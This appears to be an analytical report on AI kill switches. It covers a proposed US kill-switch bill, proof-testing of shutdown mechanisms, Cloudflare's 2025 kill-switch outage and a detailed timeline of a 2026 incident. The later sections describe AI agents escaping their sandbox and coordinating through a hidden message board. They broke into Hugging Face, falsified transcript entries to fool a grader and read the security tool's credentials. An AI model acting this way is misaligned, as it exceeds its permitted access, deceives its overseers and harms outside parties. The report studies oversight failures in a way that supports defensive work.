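The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

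Supporters argue mainly that no existing law requires AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds a commercial reason in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). He compares the switch to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects companies with reliable controls to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. The same announcement cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll question was general, so the result is little evidence of whether voters want this particular department to decide.

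The government can also stop a model without such a law, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power to do this but no coherent framework for using it. The bill would at least add defined incidents, a duty to act proportionately and a route to court, but it doesn't forbid the government to use export controls again.

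### What critics object to

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, Lawfare, 2026) argues that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch shuts off and when using it is justified.

Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide whether to order a shutdown under the bill. The two officials whom the Secretary must consult belong to the same administration, so the main independent check would be the courts, which would get involved only after the shutdown.

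It is less clear what the order would shut off. The bill lists possible actions, including slowing a model down or disabling one capability, and requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But one model may serve millions of unrelated users, and a company that hasn't prepared for a partial stop may have to shut everything down, as Anthropic did in June.

The third objection is the strongest. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum amount of harm. If the model behind Yue's agent met the cost and revenue tests, her deleted emails might count as a covered incident. Any shutdown order would still have to be proportionate, so a national shutdown over one inbox is very unlikely, but the definition leaves a lot to the department's judgement. The bill also sets no end date for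 an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a shutdown could last much longer than the danger.

The bill may not cover the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation when they began the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also notes that one of the models involved was unreleased, while the bill applies to companies that offer the system to others. Lieu's office still says the bill addresses the incident. The text partly supports this, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's computers have arguably left that environment. The bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", so Congress would need to settle the point in the text.

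CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the required switch a backdoor that attackers will look for. The Clipper Chip was a US encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison only partly holds, because the chip gave the government its own access, whereas the bill leaves the switch with the company and lets the government order its use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The article is more persuasive about dependence. Banks and power companies that rely on one model would all lose it at once if it were shut off, and foreign governments may avoid American agents for that reason.

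Opponents also doubt that a switch would work in the worst case. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The lockout is a reason to keep the switch out of the operating tools' reach, even though the article compares the scenario to science fiction. The bill requires companies to be able to stop a model but doesn't require that separation, though CISA could add it in its rules.

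A national kill switch also can't stop systems abroad. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for one in September 2026, and its headline warns of superintelligent systems built in the United States. A national switch can still protect people from systems run by the country's own companies.

Delay may limit the American bill more than any of these objections. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the bill doesn't give the department a live view of their systems. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. A government order could help with a danger that lasts for weeks, or prevent a company from restarting too soon, but a fast fault would be over before the department heard of it. The company's own staff, or an outside party that watches the system continuously as a clearing firm does,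 would have to stop that kind of fault.

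## How alarms and kill switches are tested

Customers complain within hours if the refund agent breaks down, but nobody notices a broken kill switch until someone presses it and the refunds continue. Engineers look for such hidden failures with proof tests, which are scheduled trials of a protective device that otherwise sits idle.

### Why idle safeguards decay

A safeguard can stop working even if nobody touches it, because the things it depends on change. Suppose the shop moves to a new sign-in service in March, and nobody registers the night desk's hardware key with it. In June the payment company renames a field in its refund notices, so the counting rule no longer counts any refunds. In September the employee whose phone receives the alerts leaves. Honest refunds still go through, so no customer complains.

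HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* describes the same problem in process plants, where the chance that a safety system contains an undetected dangerous failure keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the failure.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had trouble with its "break glass" procedures, which give staff extra access in an emergency. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that during two outages in late 2025, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. It adds that the procedures will have to change whenever the security technology does.

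The refund shop's false alarms serve as unplanned tests. Its two counting rules raise one every five or six days, and the written procedure is to pause refunds before checking them. Each false alarm therefore tests the count, the phone call, the stop button and the block at the gateway. It doesn't test the automatic cutoff at 30 refunds a minute, the revocation of credentials or the backup call to the payment company, so any of these could stay broken for years.

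### The chance of failure on demand

Suppose hidden failures occur at an average rate λ, and the shop tests the switch at intervals of length *T*. At time *t* after a successful test, the probability that the switch has failed is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. An emergency is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so the shop needs the average over the interval:

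(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

The probability that the device has failed climbs from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next, and the average is half that. Engineers call this average the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret it as the average share of time the device is out of action.

If the shop's switch develops one hidden failure every two years, λ is 0.5 a year:

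| Proof tests | λ*T*/2 | Without the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 21% |
| Quarterly | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Monthly | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The last column averages the full expression, so it shows how much the approximation depends on failures being rare. The approximation slightly overstates the risk for yearly tests and is almost exact for monthly ones.

The formula also assumes that repairs are immediate. If the agent keeps running while the switch is broken, Lundteigen and Rausand add λ multiplied by the average repair time. A one-week repair would add about 1 percentage point, increasing the monthly figure by half. The shop can avoid this by pausing the agent until the switch works.

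An owner can also solve the formula for *T* to choose the test interval. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the instruction in IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, to set test frequency by this kind of calculation. For a 1% chance of failure on demand, the shop would need *T* = 2 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.04 years, or a test about every 15 days. The shop won't know λ at first, so it should begin with frequent tests and count the failures they find.

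A backup switch helps less when a single fault can disable both switches. If the shop tests both switches every month and they fail independently, the chance that both are broken is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.06%. If 10% of failures disable both, for example because both switches depend on one list of authorised employees, the chance rises to about 0.26%, and shared causes account for four fifths of it.

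### Partial tests of valves

The formula's remaining assumption is that each test finds every failure. In a chemical plant, an emergency valve may stand open for years, and closing it fully to test it would halt production. Engineers can instead run a partial-stroke test, in which they close the valve partway and reopen it. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would seal the pipe.

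HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through a valve with illustrative failure rates:

| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial-stroke test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid that releases the valve doesn't work | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve doesn't close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

If the plant tests the valve only at its four-yearly shutdown, the chance of failure on demand is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 3.2%. Partial tests every three months reduce it to 1.5%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from failures that partial tests can't find, so even hourly partial tests would leave 1.4%.

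The refund shop's false alarms are like partial-stroke tests because they exercise only part of the kill switch. Suppose monthly tests of the button and the gateway could find four fifths of the switch's hidden failures, and only a yearly test of the whole sequence could find the rest. The chance of failure on demand would be 6.7%, with 1.7% from failures the monthly tests can find and 5% from those that only the full test can find. A second full test each year would lower the total by 2.5 percentage points, a larger reduction than the shop would get from running the monthly tests twice as often.

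Software also has failures that do not develop over time. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that engineers designed the average probability of failure on demand mainly for hardware, and that a constant chance of failure per use is more appropriate for on-demand software. The λ*T*/2 model fits a key that expires or an employee who leaves, but a bug in the stop program has been there from the start, so the shop needs a different calculation for it.

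### What a run of successes proves

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. As with the on-time drills, a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 clean stops in a row, which monthly tests would need 25 years to provide. Twelve clean tests in a year rule out only failure rates above about 22%. (For so few trials, 3/*n* is a little too high.)

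Eypasch (1995) used this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to warn surgeons about reports of operations with no serious complications. In the published series he checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in some series and 12% in others, depending on their size.

The bound is a worst case consistent with the test results, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often the switch will fail. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If the shop ran 100 clean tests on each of four parts and added the bounds, it would get 12%, compared with 3% from 100 clean tests of the whole chain.

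The trials must also be independent and resemble a real emergency. A program could press the stop button 300 times in an afternoon on a test copy of the system, but every press would use the same code, network and kind of refund. The results would be good evidence that the button works in that situation, but almost no evidence that it works during a network fault. Strictly, the count of trials also starts again whenever the shop changes the software.

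### Flight termination at rocket ranges

Rockets that could endanger the public carry a flight termination system, which destroys or disables the vehicle if it goes off course. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011) required a predicted reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through trials alone would take about 3,000 firings without a failure, each of which would destroy a rocket. The regulation therefore required an analysis based on the reliability of the components. Operators also had to identify functions they could not test, and single causes that could disable both a component and its backup.

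Carrying a destruct system on many flights proves little about whether it would work, because a flight on which nobody needs to destroy the rocket mainly shows that the system doesn't go off by accident. *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* notes that the Space Shuttle's boosters carried theirs on more than 70 flights without a failure. Even if each flight had been a full trial, 70 successes would only put an upper limit of about 4% on the failure rate.

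FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft from the US aviation regulator, covers launches where the system has to meet a lower reliability standard of 90% at 95% confidence. It calls for an end-to-end test in the final flight configuration, no more than 14 days before the first planned launch date. The operator must repeat the test if anything later casts doubt on the system, such as a lightning strike or someone unplugging a connector. If a test fails, the operator must find the root cause, check similar components for the same problem and get the correction approved before flight.

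The refund shop could apply the same rule about repeating tests by retesting its kill switch after adopting a new sign-in service or changing the staff rota. Like unplugging a connector, either change could stop the switch from working. If the shop waited for the next monthly test, the agent would keep running with a switch that might not work.

An analysis of components can miss that a kill switch acts too slowly, as happened on the first full Starship flight in April 2023. The rocket lost control and its termination system issued a destruct command. According to SpaceX, all the detonators fired as expected, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. But Jonathan O’Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that the rocket then tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the sea. Elon Musk said that the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord.

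### An end-to-end test of the refund agent

The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it checked that the gateway displays "blocked" but not whether customers still receive money. An end-to-end test introduces a harmless fault, then checks the payment company's own records.

The shop first places 200 one-euro orders with its own payment cards and tells the payment company about the test. A test leader keeps a list of the order numbers to identify these refunds as artificial. The list is hidden from the employee on call and unavailable to the counting rule, because a visible "TEST" label could change how either responds. A small program, running as one of the agent's helpers, then requests 20 of these refunds a minute. This simulates the fast fault without requiring the agent itself to malfunction.

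| Step | What the test leader checks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every marked refund appears in the gateway's log and the payment company's notices | 10 seconds |
| Detect | The count crosses seven in a minute and raises an alert | 80 seconds |
| Decide | The employee on call answers, opens the observation interface and decides to stop | 5 minutes |
| Stop | The button in that interface blocks refunds, and the confirmation appears | 60 seconds |
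| Finish | Refunds already sent go through, and no others follow | 30 seconds |

The limits come from the shop's time-budget plan and add up to eight of the ten minutes available. The leader should record each time separately. If the employee took two minutes to decide and the stop took four, the total would be acceptable, but the stop would have failed its test. On another night, the same slow stop after a slower decision would exceed the budget.

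After the stop, the leader checks that nothing can still issue refunds by attempting more marked refunds through the gateway, from a queue, from a scheduled task and with the agent's old credentials. Every attempt must fail, and the payment company's list must show that none went through.

The test also covers restarting. The leader tries to release the stop from the observation interface, which should be impossible, then follows the real procedure and checks that waiting refunds go out gradually. Finally, the leader reverses every change made for the test, because an alert muted for the test and then forgotten would be a hidden failure.

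A real fault could develop during the exercise. The leader should watch the unmarked refunds separately and call off the test if they rise.

Tests of single parts are still useful because they are easy to run and show where a problem lies. But each part can pass its own test while the connection between two of them is broken. For example, the shop can send a test message to the night phone every day, but that message would arrive even if the counting rule had stopped reading the payment company's notices.

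The shop should also repeat the full test under worse conditions, one at a time at first:

| Condition | How to create it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Send 100 times the usual number of log entries | Alerts or stop commands that wait behind other traffic |
| Degraded network | Delay or drop messages, then cut the main connection | A missing confirmation, or a backup that needs the same network |
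| Helper agents running | Press stop while several helpers are partway through a task | Work that continues after the main agent has ended |
| Usual responder absent | Leave the alert unanswered | An out-of-date rota, or a timer that doesn't pause refunds |

Earlier failures suggest testing under heavy load and with the main network down. Knight Capital's monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one. A separate run at 40 refunds a minute would test the automatic cutoff.

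### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare staff followed a standard procedure to use a kill switch that had worked several times before. It still caused an outage affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company serves (Cloudflare, 2025).

That week, researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used kit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects incoming requests for attacks, and the company wanted it to hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory, instead of 128 kilobytes. Engineers introduced this change gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size. The tool didn't affect customers and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

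The operators used a kill switch designed to quickly disable a misbehaving firewall rule. Its commands went through a system that reaches every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. Nobody had used the kill switch before on the type of rule they disabled, an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules.

The switch skipped the second set of rules, as intended. But the next piece of code was written to expect results from every "execute" rule, and the program failed when it tried to read results that didn't exist. Visitors saw an error message instead of the website. The mistake had been in the code for many years, and it affected only websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of Cloudflare's rules. The newer version, written in a programming language with stricter checks, did not have the error.

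| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The command begins to reach the servers |
| 08:48 | The command has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts fire and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the command |
| 09:12 | All traffic returns to normal |

The alerts took three minutes and the reversal took another 21 minutes. Cloudflare later admitted that security systems had kept staff from their tools during this outage, so access problems probably account for some of the delay.

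The earlier successes involved other types of rule, and even 300 successful uses on rules that block traffic would not have shown whether the switch worked on a rule that runs other rules. An owner should therefore list the types of action that a switch can disable and test the switch on each type at least once. For the refund agent, that means stopping a single refund, a batch, a scheduled refund and a refund that a helper requested. Testing the switch on one "execute" rule, on a few servers carrying suitable traffic, would probably have exposed Cloudflare's error.

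Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because systems always end up behaving in ways nobody expected, and people then need controls they can change while the system is running.

### Whether live tests are worth the risk

Owners have good reason to fear that a live test will cause an outage, since even careful safety work can cause one. After its two outages, Cloudflare set out to replace risky manual steps with safer automatic ones. Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change meant to automate one of those steps.

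The shop can include this risk in the cost of a test. Let each test cost *c*, let faults occur *D* times a year, and let a broken switch add *L* to the loss from each fault. The expected yearly cost is:

*c*/*T* + *DL*λ*T*/2

The first term falls as tests become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*c* / (λ*DL*)).

Suppose a test costs the shop €200, the same as a false alarm. If the fast fault happens once a year and a broken switch prolongs it by an hour, *L* is €60,000 and the best interval is about six weeks. If one test in 100 also caused an outage costing €10,000, the average cost of a test would rise to €300 and the best interval to about seven weeks. Testing only once a year would make sense if each test cost around €15,000. The risk of an outage is therefore a reason to make tests safer and perhaps a little less frequent, but it seldom justifies giving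 them up.

These intervals depend on the shop's guesses for λ and *D*. As a rougher check, HSE says the number of real emergencies expected between two tests should be far below one. Otherwise, an emergency will probably happen before a test reveals the hidden failure.

Testing in stages reduces the harm when something goes wrong. The shop can first test the stop on a copy of the system, then on one test customer's case, then on one agent during a quiet hour, and finally on all of its agents. At each stage, somebody watches honest refunds and reverses the stop if they fail in an unexpected way. By May 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most internal configuration changes in stages and reversing them automatically if a problem appears. The staged changes include the kind of control involved in the December outage.

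Gradual release conflicts with the purpose of a kill switch, because a stop that takes 20 minutes to reach every server would exceed the shop's time budget. The shop can instead test each kind of stop in stages beforehand, then send the same command everywhere at once in an emergency.

Under current US launch regulations (eCFR), damage from a test doesn't count as a mishap if the operator has arranged the test with the FAA in advance and stated its objectives, limits, expected outcomes and risks. The exception doesn't apply if the test kills or seriously injures anyone, damages outsiders' property, or sends hazardous debris outside the agreed area. A similar agreement inside a company would let staff run a test without fearing blame for a short interruption that everyone had accepted.

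Tests need to give people practice as well as check the software. Previously, only a handful of Cloudflare staff had emergency access, with few tools. The company created backup access to 18 important services and tried it first with small teams, then on 7 April 2026 in a drill with more than 200 people. The drill gave engineers practice using the access under pressure, though a planned exercise can't show how they would respond to an unexpected call at night.

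Some stops are too dangerous to test in full. A robotaxi company, for example, shouldn't halt hundreds of cars in city traffic to see whether the command works. It can instead stop a few cars on a closed site, send the fleet-wide command while the cars are parked at their depots, and simulate the effect on the streets. Like partial-stroke tests, these trials leave some failures undetected, such as two stopped cars that block each other at a junction the simulation doesn't include.

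## The 2026 OpenAI agent incident, from first signal to shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but they found one another through a shared service for downloading software and used it as a message board.

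About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

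OpenAI already had logs, security alerts and ways to stop its agents. The timeline therefore tests whether the three parts worked together.

### Signals and responses

All times are in UTC.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July outage remain unaware of the board's existence |
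| 27 June | A security tool reports agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the download service, and staff find signs of an intruder with administrator access | Staff open a security incident, revoke the agents' credentials and begin rebuilding the service |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service is running | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
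| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | None at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Agents are still active in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool reports unusual activity by accounts tied to the download service | Responders begin stopping evaluations at 17:37 |
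| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
| 23 July | Other work still uses the same family of models | Staff report all of the family's workloads shut down |
| 25 July | Investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and inference (use of the trained model) on the main model involved |
| 29 July | Staff find another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family still in use | They shut it down |

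OpenAI's link to the intrusion came to light almost by chance. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### How long each step took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The internal team's observation in late May | Responders begin stopping evaluations | About 54 days |
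| The alert of 27 June | Responders begin stopping evaluations | 22 days |
| The first command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 7 days 20 hours |
| The alert of 19 July | Responders begin stopping evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping evaluations | OpenAI shuts down the last checkpoint it reports | About 10 days |

The first figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the observation only to around 26 May.

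The agents continued to gain access during the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown. By 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines behind the download service. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the evaluations, an agent solved the task it had originally been given.

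By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for more than six days. It seems to have ended partly through luck. METR found that many agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, roughly nine hours after the first command. All eleven agents it identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

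### Hugging Face's detection time

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. Hugging Face therefore detected and contained the attack within about 46 hours of the first command on its servers. OpenAI took about four times as long to receive the alert that began its response.

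skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's own figure of roughly two and a half days inside its systems. This probably counts from 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first got a server to reveal confidential data.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because attacks on software were normal during its evaluation, whereas any intruder on Hugging Face's servers was a problem. But OpenAI had received its first signals weeks earlier. Hugging Face wasn't satisfied with its own speed. The attack spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

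### Whether the logs were reliable

The investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96, or about 7%. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Distinguishing the transcripts from those logs helps in comparing the two statements.

| Record | What it contained | What the investigators or OpenAI found |
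|---|---|---|
| Log files on an agent's own virtual computer | A local account of the agent's actions | Agents edited and deleted entries, without affecting the transcripts METR used |
| Transcripts that METR read | Each agent's reasoning, its commands and their results | At least 96 contained false entries |
| Message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | No successful edits or deletions seen, but METR couldn't rule them out |
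| Logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read | OpenAI doesn't specify | No effect from the attempts OpenAI observed |

The agents aimed to deceive an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts and check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations at the time.

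METR thinks a grader checking for cheating would probably have read transcripts like those METR examined. If OpenAI's monitors read them too, the two statements appear to conflict. They could both be true if the monitors use a separate record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it. METR found no successful change of that kind up to 13 July. In the cases it did find, the information was already false when the system recorded it, so even an accurate recorder could preserve it.

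The second explanation seems plausible, but the published reports don't settle the question. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope.

The practical damage was probably small. All the false entries METR found were obvious tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. But METR couldn't rule out subtler cases, and an investigator who looked only at the commands and results could have been misled. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual computer had been reset, although METR estimates that it had over 90% of the activity on the main board.

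Hugging Face's records were more useful for connecting the two investigations. They contained the address of OpenAI's download service and an outside account that OpenAI had identified separately. Controlling their own sandbox did not give the agents control of both companies' records.

OpenAI's logs were also less independent than they needed to be. The security tool was a separate product, but agents could reach its sensor credentials once they had broken into the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI's timeline doesn't record any attempt to use those credentials to silence the tool. More worryingly, California says OpenAI later reported, in early October, that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

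### Signals without a threshold

OpenAI had enough information to act before the attack. By late June, one team had seen the unauthorised internet access, and on-call staff had linked the suspicious network activity to agents using the download service as a message board. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know that the board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. They saw an intrusion into the download service and fixed the weaknesses they had found in it.

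The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is understandable. Agents in a hacking test will scan networks, so the alert had a possible innocent explanation. No rule required a response, so staff had to decide during the alert how much hacking warranted one.

A threshold based on the sandbox's boundary would have been easier to apply. If an evaluation is supposed to have no internet access, a single outside connection can trigger a pause. OpenAI allowed limited access in some experiments, which would have needed a list of permitted destinations instead. A second rule could have covered any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

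The cost rule also supports a pause. If a breach costs 100 times as much as pausing an evaluation, pausing has the lower expected cost whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing a breach. By 27 June, staff had already confirmed that the agents were using the download service in unintended ways.

The decision to restart deserves at least as much criticism. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. Staff had fixed the known weaknesses by 7 July, but leaders still didn't understand how the agents were cooperating. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06. A rule requiring someone to explain the agents' behaviour before restarting might have prevented the attack, even though none of the earlier warnings had.

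OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's own summary, a blog post from the same day, says they "should have".

### How many steps a complete stop took

OpenAI could stop a particular evaluation, but it had no single command that stopped everything connected with the incident.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
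| 19 July, from 17:37 | ExploitGym runs already under way | New runs, and accounts and programs the agents had created |
| Early on 20 July | Six programs and 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and 311 storage areas used for messages | Routes out of the research network |
| During 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and at first all outbound network access from this research environment | Other work with the same models |
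| By 23 July | All workloads that staff knew to involve the model family | Some training or use of the main model, and an overlooked checkpoint |
| 25 July | Training and use of the main model and models derived from it | The overlooked checkpoint |
| 29 July | That checkpoint | Nothing further that OpenAI reports |

A complete halt therefore took at least six steps over about ten days. OpenAI describes the last checkpoint as receiving little traffic and doesn't say that it caused any harm. But it was discovered six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down, which suggests that the list of running models was incomplete.

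Even an instant kill switch for the main model would not have stopped every agent, because some of those that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July used a different internal model. Stopping every ExploitGym run would have covered both models, so the responders needed to be able to stop work by evaluation as well as by model. The agents using the second model gained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the download service. The responders therefore also had to remove what the agents had left behind.

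### OpenAI's new response targets

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and changed what happens after an alert:

| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity | A goal |
| Call staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In place |
| Pause the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | An expectation |
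| End an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time | In development |
| Find and halt work across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development |

OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation, who must respond, and who can approve a restart. These rules address the main failure on 27 June more directly than a better detector would.

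If both 30-minute targets hold, staff should decide to pause within an hour of detection. On 19 July, that decision would have come 1 hour 40 minutes before the agents had read the security tool's credentials. On 11 July, it would have come soon enough to prevent most of the spread through Hugging Face, which took nearly 13 hours, but too late to protect the first secrets. Agents obtained confidential data three minutes after uploading a malicious file, and posted credentials to the message board 26 minutes after that.

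An owner who can't tolerate the loss of a single credential therefore has less than an hour to stop such agents. OpenAI says it ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems. An automatic pause at the sandbox boundary seems justified even sooner, because pausing a test is much less disruptive than interrupting a service that customers depend on.

### Whether the present monitor would have caught it

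OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating and about attacking systems outside their task. There was also time to catch them, since they had regained internet access more than three days before the breach.

But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and for its retrospective reviews it had specifically made the monitor better at recognising the behaviour involved. A detector will usually do well on the case its designers used to improve it. A fairer test would use incidents the designers hadn't seen and report the number of false alarms. OpenAI gives no false-alarm figure with this claim.

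The call would also have helped only if staff had responded effectively. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the evaluation continue. An extra day's warning is useful only if the new pause rule works as intended.

OpenAI had left these monitors off in the evaluations where agents ran with reduced safeguards. It had a good reason to disable controls that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. But the monitors read the models' reasoning without blocking anything, so OpenAI could have turned them on and still measured the models' full ability. It now requires this monitoring for evaluations in which models of this capability use tools.

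### What the outside investigation could examine

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the message boards in May, the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation process and plans for improvement. The report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it does not independently assess why OpenAI's earlier responses failed.

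Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR caught errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators, although they noticed no specific case of lying.

OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free computing access for the analysis and could redact non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also says it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stands by its findings. OpenAI twice supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps, which makes the final report much more reliable than one based on the first visit alone.

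### Detection, governance and the law

A broader objection to OpenAI's response is that better detection doesn't amount to governance. A monitor can show that an agent has left its sandbox, but someone must have the duty and authority to stop it, and someone else must be able to check whether they did. The objection applies well to the June alert. OpenAI's new rules on escalation and restarting partly answer it, and an internal safety group and a board committee review the changes. But the August plan leaves the decision to pause with OpenAI's own staff and gives no outside body a live view of the alerts.

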